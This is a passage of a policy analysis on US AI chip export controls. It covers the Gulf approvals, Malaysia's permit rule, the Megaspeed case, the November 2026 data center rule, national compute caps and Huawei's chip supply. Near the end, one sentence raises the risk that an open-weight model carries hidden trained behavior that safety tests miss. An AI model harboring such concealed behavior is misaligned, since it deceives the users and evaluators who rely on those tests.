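The Trump administration made offers to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. By total processing performance, each approval equaled about 135,000 H100s, or 2.7 times the cap that the January 2025 rule would have set for an entire country. G42's approval covered only 7% of the 500,000 chips a year that the Emirati agreement envisaged, so Washington kept most of its leverage for later.

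Both companies had to accept security and reporting requirements, but Commerce didn't publish a list of them as detailed as the one BIS wrote for validated end users. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies have met the requirements or compare them with those on the BIS list.

BIS moved the Emirates into its favored country group in July 2026. It may have done so because it was satisfied with Emirati security, because the Emirates had invested in American AI infrastructure, or because they were a valuable diplomatic partner.

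Approval also does not mean delivery, and some of the early deliveries went to an American company. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the Emirates under earlier licenses and had permission for another 60,400. An A100 has about a third of an H100's processing performance, so these are equivalent to roughly 7,000 and 19,000 H100s. American standards came with these chips because the operator is American, so they provide little evidence of whether G42 or Humain runs its own data centers differently.

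### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's July 2025 rule required a permit and 30 days' notice to export American AI chips. The rule changed Malaysia's own law and applied to every company there, unlike G42's commitments. Malaysia adopted it without receiving a quota or a validated operator in return.

The threat of new restrictions probably influenced Malaysia. Earlier that month, the press had reported that Washington was drafting license requirements for Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia was also negotiating over American tariffs. It had its own interest in not becoming known as a smuggling route after Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. How much each factor contributed is unclear.

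The rule covered chips leaving Malaysia but did not require anyone to record who imported them, how well the importers guarded them or who rented them. That helps explain why, more than a year later, the trade minister had to ask Washington for the importers' names. A smuggler willing to lie to American officials could also ship chips out without applying for a Malaysian permit.

BIS named Malaysia a diversion risk anyway, so other governments may conclude that passing a law is not enough. That could lead them to enforce their laws better or to stop trying.

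### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based data center company, had not accepted the 19 requirements, so its case can't show that such conditions fail. It better illustrates how American officials check on a foreign operator and how long that takes.

According to the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1, 2026.

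Megaspeed says it follows all applicable laws, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). This could be true even if it had many Chinese customers, because BIS did not treat remote access as an export at the time. But selling chips to Megaspeed required a license if the company had a Chinese parent, and so did moving the chips to China. Investigators therefore have to establish who owns the company as well as where the chips are, which they cannot do by inspecting the servers alone.

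The strongest action so far came from Nvidia, which could stop selling to Megaspeed without proving anything in court. A supplier's refusal to sell is a powerful sanction against any company that depends on new chips. But Nvidia also earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen. AsiaOne reports that in August 2025 Nvidia directly asked the Commerce investigators for a meeting. House Democrats are now asking whether Commerce let Nvidia interfere. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and get guidance.

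### Inspectors and compliance on paper

Singapore helped the American agents inspect Megaspeed. In a less cooperative country, they might not have been allowed in. BIS also had only about a dozen export control officers abroad as of 2024, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia as well as Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects, and an officer visiting one a week would need more than two years to see them all.

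The January 2025 rule would have eased this shortage by relying on outside assessors for the yearly security checks. Assessors can verify that a building has guards and that its servers have the right settings, but they are less likely to discover that a customer is a front for another company or that chips recorded as broken have left the country.

The example above shows roughly how much checking is needed. An operator that claims to comply but secretly keeps its Chinese business earns an extra $10 million a year. If it were caught and lost its approval and the extra chips for three years, it would forgo the $30 million it would have earned by complying. On those figures, cheating is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above one in three. Fines and prison sentences lower that threshold, but only for people whom American prosecutors can reach.

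Prosecutions have increased. The Department of Justice counts seventeen people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and says Commerce's export penalties are 18 times as high as under Biden. These figures come from a statement defending the administration's record. More charges can also reflect more smuggling, as well as better enforcement. The charges are also for smuggling, which is easier to prosecute than a missing background check or an outdated security plan.

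### Conditions that change with the policy

An operator will spend money to qualify for American chips only if it believes the offer will last. In January 2025 Hughes Hubbard advised companies that wanted approval to start preparing immediately. A company that followed this advice and gave up a Chinese partner in February would have learned in May that BIS no longer intended to run the program. Competitors that had made no such changes could buy the same chips.

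Dropping Chinese customers to please the US government has looked like a worse decision for foreign companies since BIS eased its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026. A company that had given up those customers could reasonably ask why they were now eligible to buy chips directly.

President Trump added to the uncertainty on November 20, 2026, when he said his administration would not allow data centers abroad because China would take them all. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. The remark contradicts his administration's program for exporting American AI, and it has not become a rule. But an operator deciding whether a promise of future chips justifies a costly security upgrade would have to consider it.

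Some changes outlast the policy that caused them. A company that has replaced its Huawei routers is unlikely to reinstall them, but it can stop paying for guards or customer checks within a month. Rhodium Group thought rules against Chinese equipment could become standard practice in the United States and partner countries well beyond the Trump years. If so, conditions on chips would have a greater effect on what operators buy than on their daily operations.

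### Will operators drop their Chinese customers?

The November 2026 rule is much less demanding for operators than the 19 requirements were, but it is stricter about Chinese customers. Above the threshold of about 760 H100s, a data center's new chips need a license if its Chinese customers train or run models, except for recommender systems. The January 2025 rule would have let validated operators keep Chinese customers who only ran models.

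The penalty for refusing the conditions is also larger. Under the January 2025 rule, an operator that refused lost the chance to get extra chips. Now it can lose access to all new advanced chips for the affected data center, including those meant for its other customers. This applies in Germany as well as in Malaysia.

Suppose the operator in the example has 20,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for Chinese companies, which bring in $10 million of its $40 million profit. If it keeps those customers and cannot get a license, it will eventually be unable to replace aging chips, which puts the other $30 million at risk, so it has good reason to drop them. But if Chinese companies use 16,000 of its chips and bring in $32 million, it may prefer to keep them and run its existing equipment until it wears out. The incentive is therefore weakest for the operators that serve Chinese customers most, which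 are presumably the ones that worry BIS most. For them, BIS is relying on the threat of further restrictions, including adding companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

Operators can also keep Chinese customers without breaking the rule by applying for a license or staying below the threshold at each unconnected site. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

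The test also depends on knowing who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which is harder than checking for Huawei equipment. An operator that asks few questions may keep a customer whose Chinese owners are hidden behind companies in other countries, although US law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

The rule gives operators no comparable reason to improve their cybersecurity, vet their staff or replace Chinese equipment. BIS can require these changes as conditions of individual licenses, but most foreign data centers outside the restricted countries will not need a license if they have few Chinese customers. A German or Indian operator could satisfy the new rule just by canceling a few contracts.

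SemiAnalysis has tracked delayed and canceled cloud business, which is an early sign that operators are responding, though some may only be waiting for licenses. After the February 2027 deadline, BIS will have to decide whether to cut off operators that neither got a license nor gave up the business.

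## What countries lose when their chip supply is limited

A national cap of 50,000 H100 equivalents would not have affected most countries, because they had no plans to buy nearly that many chips. In a few countries, that many chips would have filled only a small part of the data centers that companies were already planning. Estimates of which countries would have reached the cap rely on arithmetic and forecasts. Some of the evidence about losses comes from the November 2026 rule, which has already delayed business in Southeast Asia.

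### Who would have reached the cap

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts. The table shows what share of each country's planned data center capacity those chips would use. Most of the plans are forecasts and announcements that CSIS collected in February 2025, and they include ordinary data centers that need few AI chips. The chip counts for India and Singapore come from State of AI's *Compute Index*. The last column assumes that every buyer relied on ordinary licenses.

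| Country | Known AI chips, in H100 equivalents | Planned data center capacity | Share that 50,000 H100s would fill | Cap reached by the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Unknown | 3,500 MW in total by 2027 | 2% | Almost certainly |
| India | 8,192 at one company, Yotta | About 3,000 MW | 2% | Almost certainly |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 135,000 approved for G42 | 406 MW by G42 | 17% | Yes, if G42 receives its chips |
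| Saudi Arabia | Up to 135,000 approved for Humain | 200 MW at one Humain site | 35% | Yes, if Humain receives its chips |
| Brazil | Unknown | Over 350 MW at one campus | 20% at most | Probably |
| Singapore | 320 at the national research center | 300 MW of expansion | 23% | Possibly |
| Switzerland | About 10,750 in one supercomputer, Alps | Unknown | – | Unclear |
| Poland | Under 5,000 in January 2025 | Unknown | – | Borderline |
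| Typical low-income country | Almost none | Very little | – | No |

Malaysia had the most to lose. According to CSIS, nearly half of its projected 2027 capacity was designed for advanced Nvidia chips, enough for about 1.2 million H100s, or 24 times the cap. India's plans were almost as large, but American hyperscalers were planning much of that capacity and could have applied for worldwide approval. The Indian conglomerate Reliance, which wanted to build a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat for $20 billion to $30 billion, could not have done so and would have needed approval as a national validated end user.

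Whether Poland would have reached the cap of 50,000 additional chips by the end of 2027 depends on how fast its stock grew. If the stock had doubled every seven months from January 2025, as the world's has, Poland would have reached the cap by about January 2027. If it had doubled only once a year, Poland would have stayed below the cap through 2027. The cap was irrelevant to low-income countries because of the price of the chips. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion, which is about a tenth of Malawi's annual GDP.

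Plans often far exceed deliveries. Humain's 200-megawatt site began with 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. In May 2025, SemiAnalysis expected G42 to order hundreds of thousands of chips for 2026, but six months later the US approved up to 35,000.

Some published rankings count unfinished data centers along with finished ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at about 15 million, so the TRG ranking must include unfinished sites.

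### Training national models

Many governments want a model trained on their own languages and laws. This takes much less computing power than a frontier model. Consider a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 from 2024. Training it takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

At 40% of full speed, 50,000 H100s would finish the training run in under four days. Even the 1,700 H100s in one buyer's small-order allowance would finish it in about three and a half months. Adapting an existing open model takes less computing power. Singapore's national research center could use its 320 H100s to train a 70-billion-weight model on another 100 billion tokens of local text in about four days.

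Renting chips abroad is also a good substitute for having them at home when training a model, because training doesn't have to happen near the model's users. The developer sends the training text once and gets the weights back. Fifteen trillion tokens take up around 60 terabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under six days, and the weights come back in about 20 minutes.

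Remote access works less well when the training data are medical or military records that a government won't send abroad. It also would not have helped Tier 2 companies train closed frontier models, the only kind the January 2025 rule barred them from training on rented chips. The caps would therefore have prevented countries such as India from competing at the frontier, while still letting them have a national model.

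### Running models near their users

A country that runs its own models needs more chips as more people use those models, so an equal cap for every country allowed far fewer chips per person in populous countries. Running a trillion-weight model day and night at 10% of full speed, 50,000 H100s would produce about 210 billion tokens a day. That is 5,800 tokens for each person in Poland, but fewer than 150, or about a hundred words, for each person in India. Many models use only part of their weights at each step and would produce more, but the ratio between the two countries would be the same.

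Users can reach models in other countries over the internet, but more slowly. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes African companies and researchers relying on cloud data centers in Europe or the United States, with severe delays, higher costs for moving data and less control over it. Light in a cable covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a message from Nairobi to Frankfurt and back takes at least 63 milliseconds, and in practice perhaps twice that. Someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice this delay, since it comes once, before the text starts to appear. But it could make a voice assistant awkward to talk to and would rule out controlling fast machinery.

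More AI chips in low-income countries would not help most people there, because they don't use the internet. Only 27% do, according to figures in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

Laws that require data to stay in the country are harder to get around. A bank under such a law can't use a model hosted in Frankfurt. It could use one in a local data center owned by Microsoft or Google, and the national cap would probably not have limited that data center. But American courts can order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, so a government worried about foreign access to its records would still want a local operator.

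*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) reviews 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. Domestic companies were the identified operators of only 19% of the AI projects by investment value, and the figures imply that American companies operated about 56%. The study did not identify an operator for the remaining 25%, so the domestic share could be considerably higher.

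### Investment and tax revenue

Remote access to chips abroad cannot replace investment in local data centers. A data center built in Australia instead of Malaysia employs no Malaysian builders and pays no Malaysian taxes, even if Malaysians use it every day.

Malaysia approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92 billion) of data center investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Data centers and cloud services made up almost 44% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021.

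These figures overstate what Malaysia would lose. Approved projects have not necessarily been built. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports the trade minister's statement that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the 1,400 megawatts of capacity given in Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

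The second reason is that much of the money goes abroad to pay for chips and servers. Thailand had a historic current account deficit in October 2026 as data center imports surged, according to Thailand Business News. The host country mainly keeps the construction work, the electricity sales, some permanent jobs and whatever tax it collects. Governments often reduce that tax to attract data centers.

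### Researchers, engineers and bargaining power

Most university research needs tens or hundreds of chips, which researchers can rent abroad if they have the money. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* argues that poor access to computing power makes it harder to process local data, and that AI systems then underrepresent local languages and values. But it also cites small research budgets and a shortage of trained people as causes. A limit on chip imports would have made little difference to a university that could not afford all the chips the small-order allowance permitted.

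Renting can make up for a shortage of chips more easily than a shortage of engineers. People learn to run a cluster of 10,000 chips by running one, so a country whose companies only rent computing power will have few people who can. A country that hosts American data centers gets some of this experience, though the American company may design its software and negotiate its contracts elsewhere. A project manager left a China-linked AI computing firm in Johor, Malaysia's main data center region, shortly before the November rule. He told Mustaffa that he might now have to change industries.

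Countries that rent computing power from foreign cloud companies have the least bargaining power. Chips that a local company owns keep working for years after the United States stops selling new ones, but a foreign cloud company can cut off a customer in a day. Hosting large data centers can also give a country leverage by making American companies dependent on its electricity and permits. The Gulf states spent two decades investing in American AI and have now begun to bring parts of its infrastructure within their own borders, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026).

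In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) expects the Gulf chip deals to serve as a "blueprint" for East Africa and South Asia. That seems optimistic for the poorer countries in those regions, which don't have the money or spare energy that the Gulf states can offer in return for chips.

### What maps of the divide can show

In the best-known research on unequal access, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford recorded where the nine largest cloud companies offered AI chips to customers. In 2025 they found data centers offering these chips in only 32 countries, about 16% of the world's total.

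*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) instead identifies individual AI data centers and adds up their power capacity. It found 13.8 gigawatts for 2024, 67% of it in the United States. The ten largest national markets account for 93% of AI capacity.

The Oxford count shows only whether a country has any AI chips in a public cloud, so it treats a small site the same as a huge one. It excludes national supercomputers and companies' private clusters. Neither study shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that location does not determine access, since many clusters serve customers elsewhere through the cloud. The maps also can't separate the effect of export controls from that of poverty or unreliable electricity. Most of the countries without AI data centers needed no US license for Nvidia's chips before 2025, but they still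 had almost none of them.

None of these studies estimates what limited access costs a country in lost income. A rough calculation shows why the answer depends mostly on remote access. Suppose a country wants 80,000 H100s and can import only 50,000. If its companies rent the other 30,000 abroad for 20 cents more per hour, the extra cost is

30,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.20 ≈ $53 million a year.

If companies can't remotely rent the chips they are unable to import, the country loses everything those chips would have produced. At a market price of $2 an hour, that output is worth at least $526 million a year to the companies. The prices are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out construction, jobs and bargaining power. But the loss is at least ten times as large as it would be with remote access, which suggests that limiting imports alone does much less economic damage than limiting both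 imports and rentals.

### The poorest countries under embargo

Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo faced limits on both. They were in Tier 3 only because of US arms embargoes unrelated to AI. The United States restricted arms sales to Zimbabwe over political violence under Robert Mugabe, and to Congo over its wars. Cambodia was in the same tier because of a 2021 embargo over human rights, corruption and Chinese military influence.

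Under the January 2025 rule, a university in Kampala, Uganda, could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. A university in Kinshasa, Congo, would have needed a license to import ten, and officials would have reviewed its application with a presumption of denial. BIS had a reason to restrict Chinese buyers so tightly, but it is hard to see how ten chips at a Congolese university would threaten the United States. The restriction probably stopped few purchases, because only about a fifth of Congo's people have electricity and hardly anyone there was trying to buy such chips.

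The November 2026 rule also applies when these countries' companies rent chips abroad. A Congolese hospital chain that rents ten H100s in Johannesburg uses little more than 1% of the amount that triggers the license requirement. The greater risk is that cloud companies will turn away all customers from embargoed countries, because checking a small customer's ownership can cost more than its business is worth.

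This restriction stopped applying to Cambodia when it left the embargo list in February 2026. The change did not require BIS to decide that the country had become a safer place for AI chips.

### Projects in the five countries since November 2026

The clearest effect so far is on deliveries. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that their orders would not arrive. The report does not mention Brazil, the fifth country on the list. Nvidia may have paused shipments only while it works out how to comply, and Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) calls the suspension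 temporary.

At least one project has lost funding. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, planned to supply computing power to ByteDance. Some of its bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). BIS meant to stop this kind of business, so Singapore's loss is a success for the rule. An executive at another cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the license as the 90-day deadline approached. Such confusion can also delay companies with no Chinese customers.

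Other signs are harder to attribute to the rule. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled and might be delayed for up to six months. But this was days before BIS released the rule, when lenders were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal as well as to expected controls. Malaysia's approvals of data center and cloud investment had slowed even earlier, from an average of 48 billion ringgit a quarter in the first half of 2026 to about 28 billion in the third quarter. Approvals of very large projects are uneven, so one slow quarter may mean little.

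An unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data center project gave the most pessimistic forecast, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that operators have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Some of that capacity may never have been likely, since the source also said that operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, even at the risk of a penalty for not using it.

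Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian data center capacity at 32% to 63%. In Malaysia, people in the industry told Teoh that about half of existing capacity served the Chinese market. Projects for non-Chinese customers should be easier to continue, especially if an American company owns the chips.

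Before the chip rule, Thai officials had asked the developers of 49 data centers to consider a voluntary pause because of pressure on power and water supplies, according to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026). That request could delay the same projects as the chip rule, though a canceled project would at least free some of the electricity and water that Thailand is short of.

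President Trump's proposal to keep American companies from building data centers abroad would hurt the projects that the chip rule exempts. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research, whose note Xinhua summarizes, estimates that American companies could move only about 36% of their overseas capacity home, because of delays for distant users, foreign regulations and a shortage of power in the United States. On that basis, it thinks the proposal could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity. Kenanga doesn't expect the effect of the American policies to become clearer until 2027.

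## Can China supply the countries left short?

Opponents of the January 2025 rule expected restricted countries to turn to China, while supporters expected China to have little to sell them for several years. So far China exports almost no AI chips, and Chinese cloud companies abroad have often relied on American chips. China's AI models, however, are available to anyone who can download them.

### How many chips Huawei makes

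Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's own output that year equals about 23 million H100s.

Huawei's entire 2026 output would not even fill the space for 1.2 million H100s that CSIS expected in Malaysia alone by 2027.

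Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000. At that price, the chip would match Nvidia's current B300 in memory speed per dollar, which often matters more than calculating speed when running a model. But Huawei has since raised the price by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The table uses the new price:

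| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion | 6.8 times |
| Memory speed | 4,000 gigabytes per second | 8,000 gigabytes per second | 2 times |
| Price | About $37,000 | About $40,000 | – |
| Operations per second per dollar | 54 billion | 338 billion | 6.3 times |
| Memory speed per dollar | 0.11 gigabytes per second | 0.2 gigabytes per second | 1.9 times |

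Epoch AI thinks the gap in practice is wider than these on-paper figures show, because Nvidia's software makes fuller use of its chips. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them into one system, but buyers must then pay for more chips and more electricity.

### Memory and manufacturing

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. Huawei used to get it from South Korea. BIS restricted those sales in December 2024, but the press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile it, as Rhodium Group noted.

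Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It breaks down that year's production by the source of the memory:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on that memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

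Analysts disagree about whether manufacturing capacity is also a limit. SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, can't buy the machines the best factories use, and it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* nonetheless forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei. The report estimated that Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 of the 60,000 wafers a month that SMIC could make with its advanced processes in 2026.

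Other customers want those wafers too. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, and demand for smartphone processors was also rising. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's capacity could sharply limit Cambricon's plan. Even if Cambricon made all 500,000 chips and they were as powerful as Huawei's average one, they would add about 290,000 H100 equivalents, and the two companies together would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

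Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The January 2025 rule's limits covered 2025 through 2027, so China could not have replaced American chips on a large scale in that period. Longer limits would be riskier because Chinese memory production is growing quickly.

### Demand inside China

Huawei can't meet demand at home. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company would put Chinese customers first and supply only small quantities abroad. He expected the global shortage of AI chips to last until about 2029, and possibly longer in China, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026).

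At the same press session, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, predicted that six or seven Chinese laboratories would train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion weights over the next two years. According to the transcript in 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), such training needs a cluster of roughly 200,000 chips. Six or seven clusters of that size would take 1.2 million to 1.4 million chips, nearly a full year of Huawei's production, not counting chips for running models. Customers have accepted price increases of 20% or more in two months, which suggests that the shortage is real, even though chip sellers have a reason to talk up demand.

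American policy toward China also affects how many chips Huawei can export. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If each was as powerful as an H200, they would match the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output, and Huawei could in principle export more of its own chips.

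Few of those chips seem to have arrived. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia put H200 sales under these licenses at less than 1% of its data center revenue, or under $890 million. If each chip sold for $30,000, that would be fewer than 30,000 chips. The November 2026 rule could worsen China's shortage, since Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia will want more computing power at home. That could leave fewer Chinese chips for Southeast Asia, where the same rule makes American chips harder to buy.

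China could still export a small share of its chips for political reasons. One percent of Huawei's output is 15,000 chips, which would be enough for several small government projects but not for a commercial data center industry like Malaysia's.

### Offers and deliveries

As of late August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad, and nobody had confirmed a completed sale, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. The known efforts had reached different stages:

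| Place | What Huawei or the buyer did | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | Huawei approached buyers | A couple of thousand chips | No completed deal |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Huawei considered offering the chips | None given | No offer reported |
| Egypt, August 2026 | Huawei bid in a government tender | 2,008 chips | Egypt announced an Nvidia-based project, apparently a separate one |
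| Malaysia, September 2026 | The government evaluated Huawei's chips | Undecided | No supplier announced by September 8 |

The Latin American plan comes from Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

Huawei offered Egypt 1,408 of its newest chips for training and 600 for running models. Together, these would equal at most about 1,000 H100s, or 0.1% of Huawei's annual output. The January 2025 rule would have let a single Tier 2 company import more than that in a year without a license.

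The bid still prompted the State Department to try to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo on September 1. Soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion AI data center built on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026).

This does not prove that Huawei lost the tender, since Egypt could buy from both Huawei and Nvidia. The Nvidia project appears to be the one that three private companies agreed on September 8 to build. Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, reports that it will start with 20 megawatts of capacity. Lee's figure of 200 megawatts may be the eventual total. Huawei's bid was for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to الاقتصادية's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن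 تتحرك*.

Malaysia may become a more important case because its government could be the first known to formally choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. In September 2026 it was leaning toward Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) identifies the chip as the 910C, Huawei's best model of 2025.

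Huawei's foreign customers also face a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 about using Ascend chips. A government may be willing to ignore that warning, but a private operator that also wants to buy from Nvidia has more to lose.

### Chinese data centers and clouds abroad

A country that can't buy enough chips could rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company instead. In February 2025 Rhodium Group found that Huawei had been building data centers abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware to run AI applications. Rhodium expected a sharp rise in Chinese investment in foreign data centers, especially in Tier 2 countries, if China ever made enough chips to compete there.

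Chinese companies now have a large presence in Southeast Asian data centers, but this is poor evidence that China can supply chips to other countries, because companies such as ByteDance went there for American chips that they could not freely buy at home. Assessing China's ability to supply others requires knowing who made the chips in these data centers as well as who is paying for them.

In the Gulf, Chinese companies have signed many agreements but few large ones. Lee reports dozens with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, mostly for surveillance and "smart city" systems. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company, in 2022. By comparison, the 35,000 Nvidia chips that the US government approved for G42 in November 2025 would cost about $1.4 billion at $40,000 each.

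The November 2026 rule requires licenses for foreign data centers with large Chinese customers, which makes it harder for Chinese clouds to expand abroad with American chips. It also affects those clouds' own customers. If Alibaba rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia to serve Malaysian banks, its access to those chips depends on the rule.

A Chinese cloud company could instead install Huawei chips abroad. Some Malaysian operators may soon have spare buildings and electricity because their Nvidia orders have stopped, which would make installation easier. The company could also serve foreign customers from data centers in China. A signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou and back, but the delay caused by distance would not be a problem for most uses. Customers would, however, have to send their data to China. Huawei's chip shortage would limit both options.

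### Models that run on anyone's chips

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign companies can download them and run them on whatever chips they have. A cloud company in India, for example, can run one on Nvidia chips without any Chinese hardware.

China's lack of chips limited DeepSeek's service but not the use of its R1 model. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app went to the top of download charts outside China, but the company had too few chips to serve all the new users, and growth stalled. American cloud companies and app developers then began offering R1 on their own chips. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, charged $2.40 per million tokens of output from R1, slightly more than DeepSeek's own price of $2.19, according to Rhodium Group. OpenAI charged $60 per million for its comparable model, o1.

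Nobody can count the foreign users of Chinese open-weight models precisely, because a company that downloads the weights doesn't have to report what it does with them. Download totals are a poor substitute, since a company may download a model a hundred times for testing or once to serve a million people. But foreign use clearly goes beyond experiments. Bresnick described American data centers serving Chinese models in 2026. In November 2025, a national AI program in Singapore released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on models from Google and Meta.

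In early 2025, several governments, including those of Italy, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan and India, restricted their agencies' use of the DeepSeek app. Their main worry was data going to China, which doesn't happen when a local company runs the model on its own servers. There is still some risk that the developer has trained the model to have hidden behavior that ordinary safety tests may not detect.

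Limits on chips could increase or decrease the use of Chinese models. A country with few chips has more reason to use small, efficient models, and Chinese developers publish many of those. But a country with few chips can run fewer copies of any model, Chinese or American.

### Influence from free models

A company that sells hardware gets money and a continuing relationship with the customer, who needs spare parts, software updates and, after a few years, new chips. The supplier's government can threaten to stop all of these. Huawei's engineers might also help run the data center, which would give the company some knowledge of what happens there.

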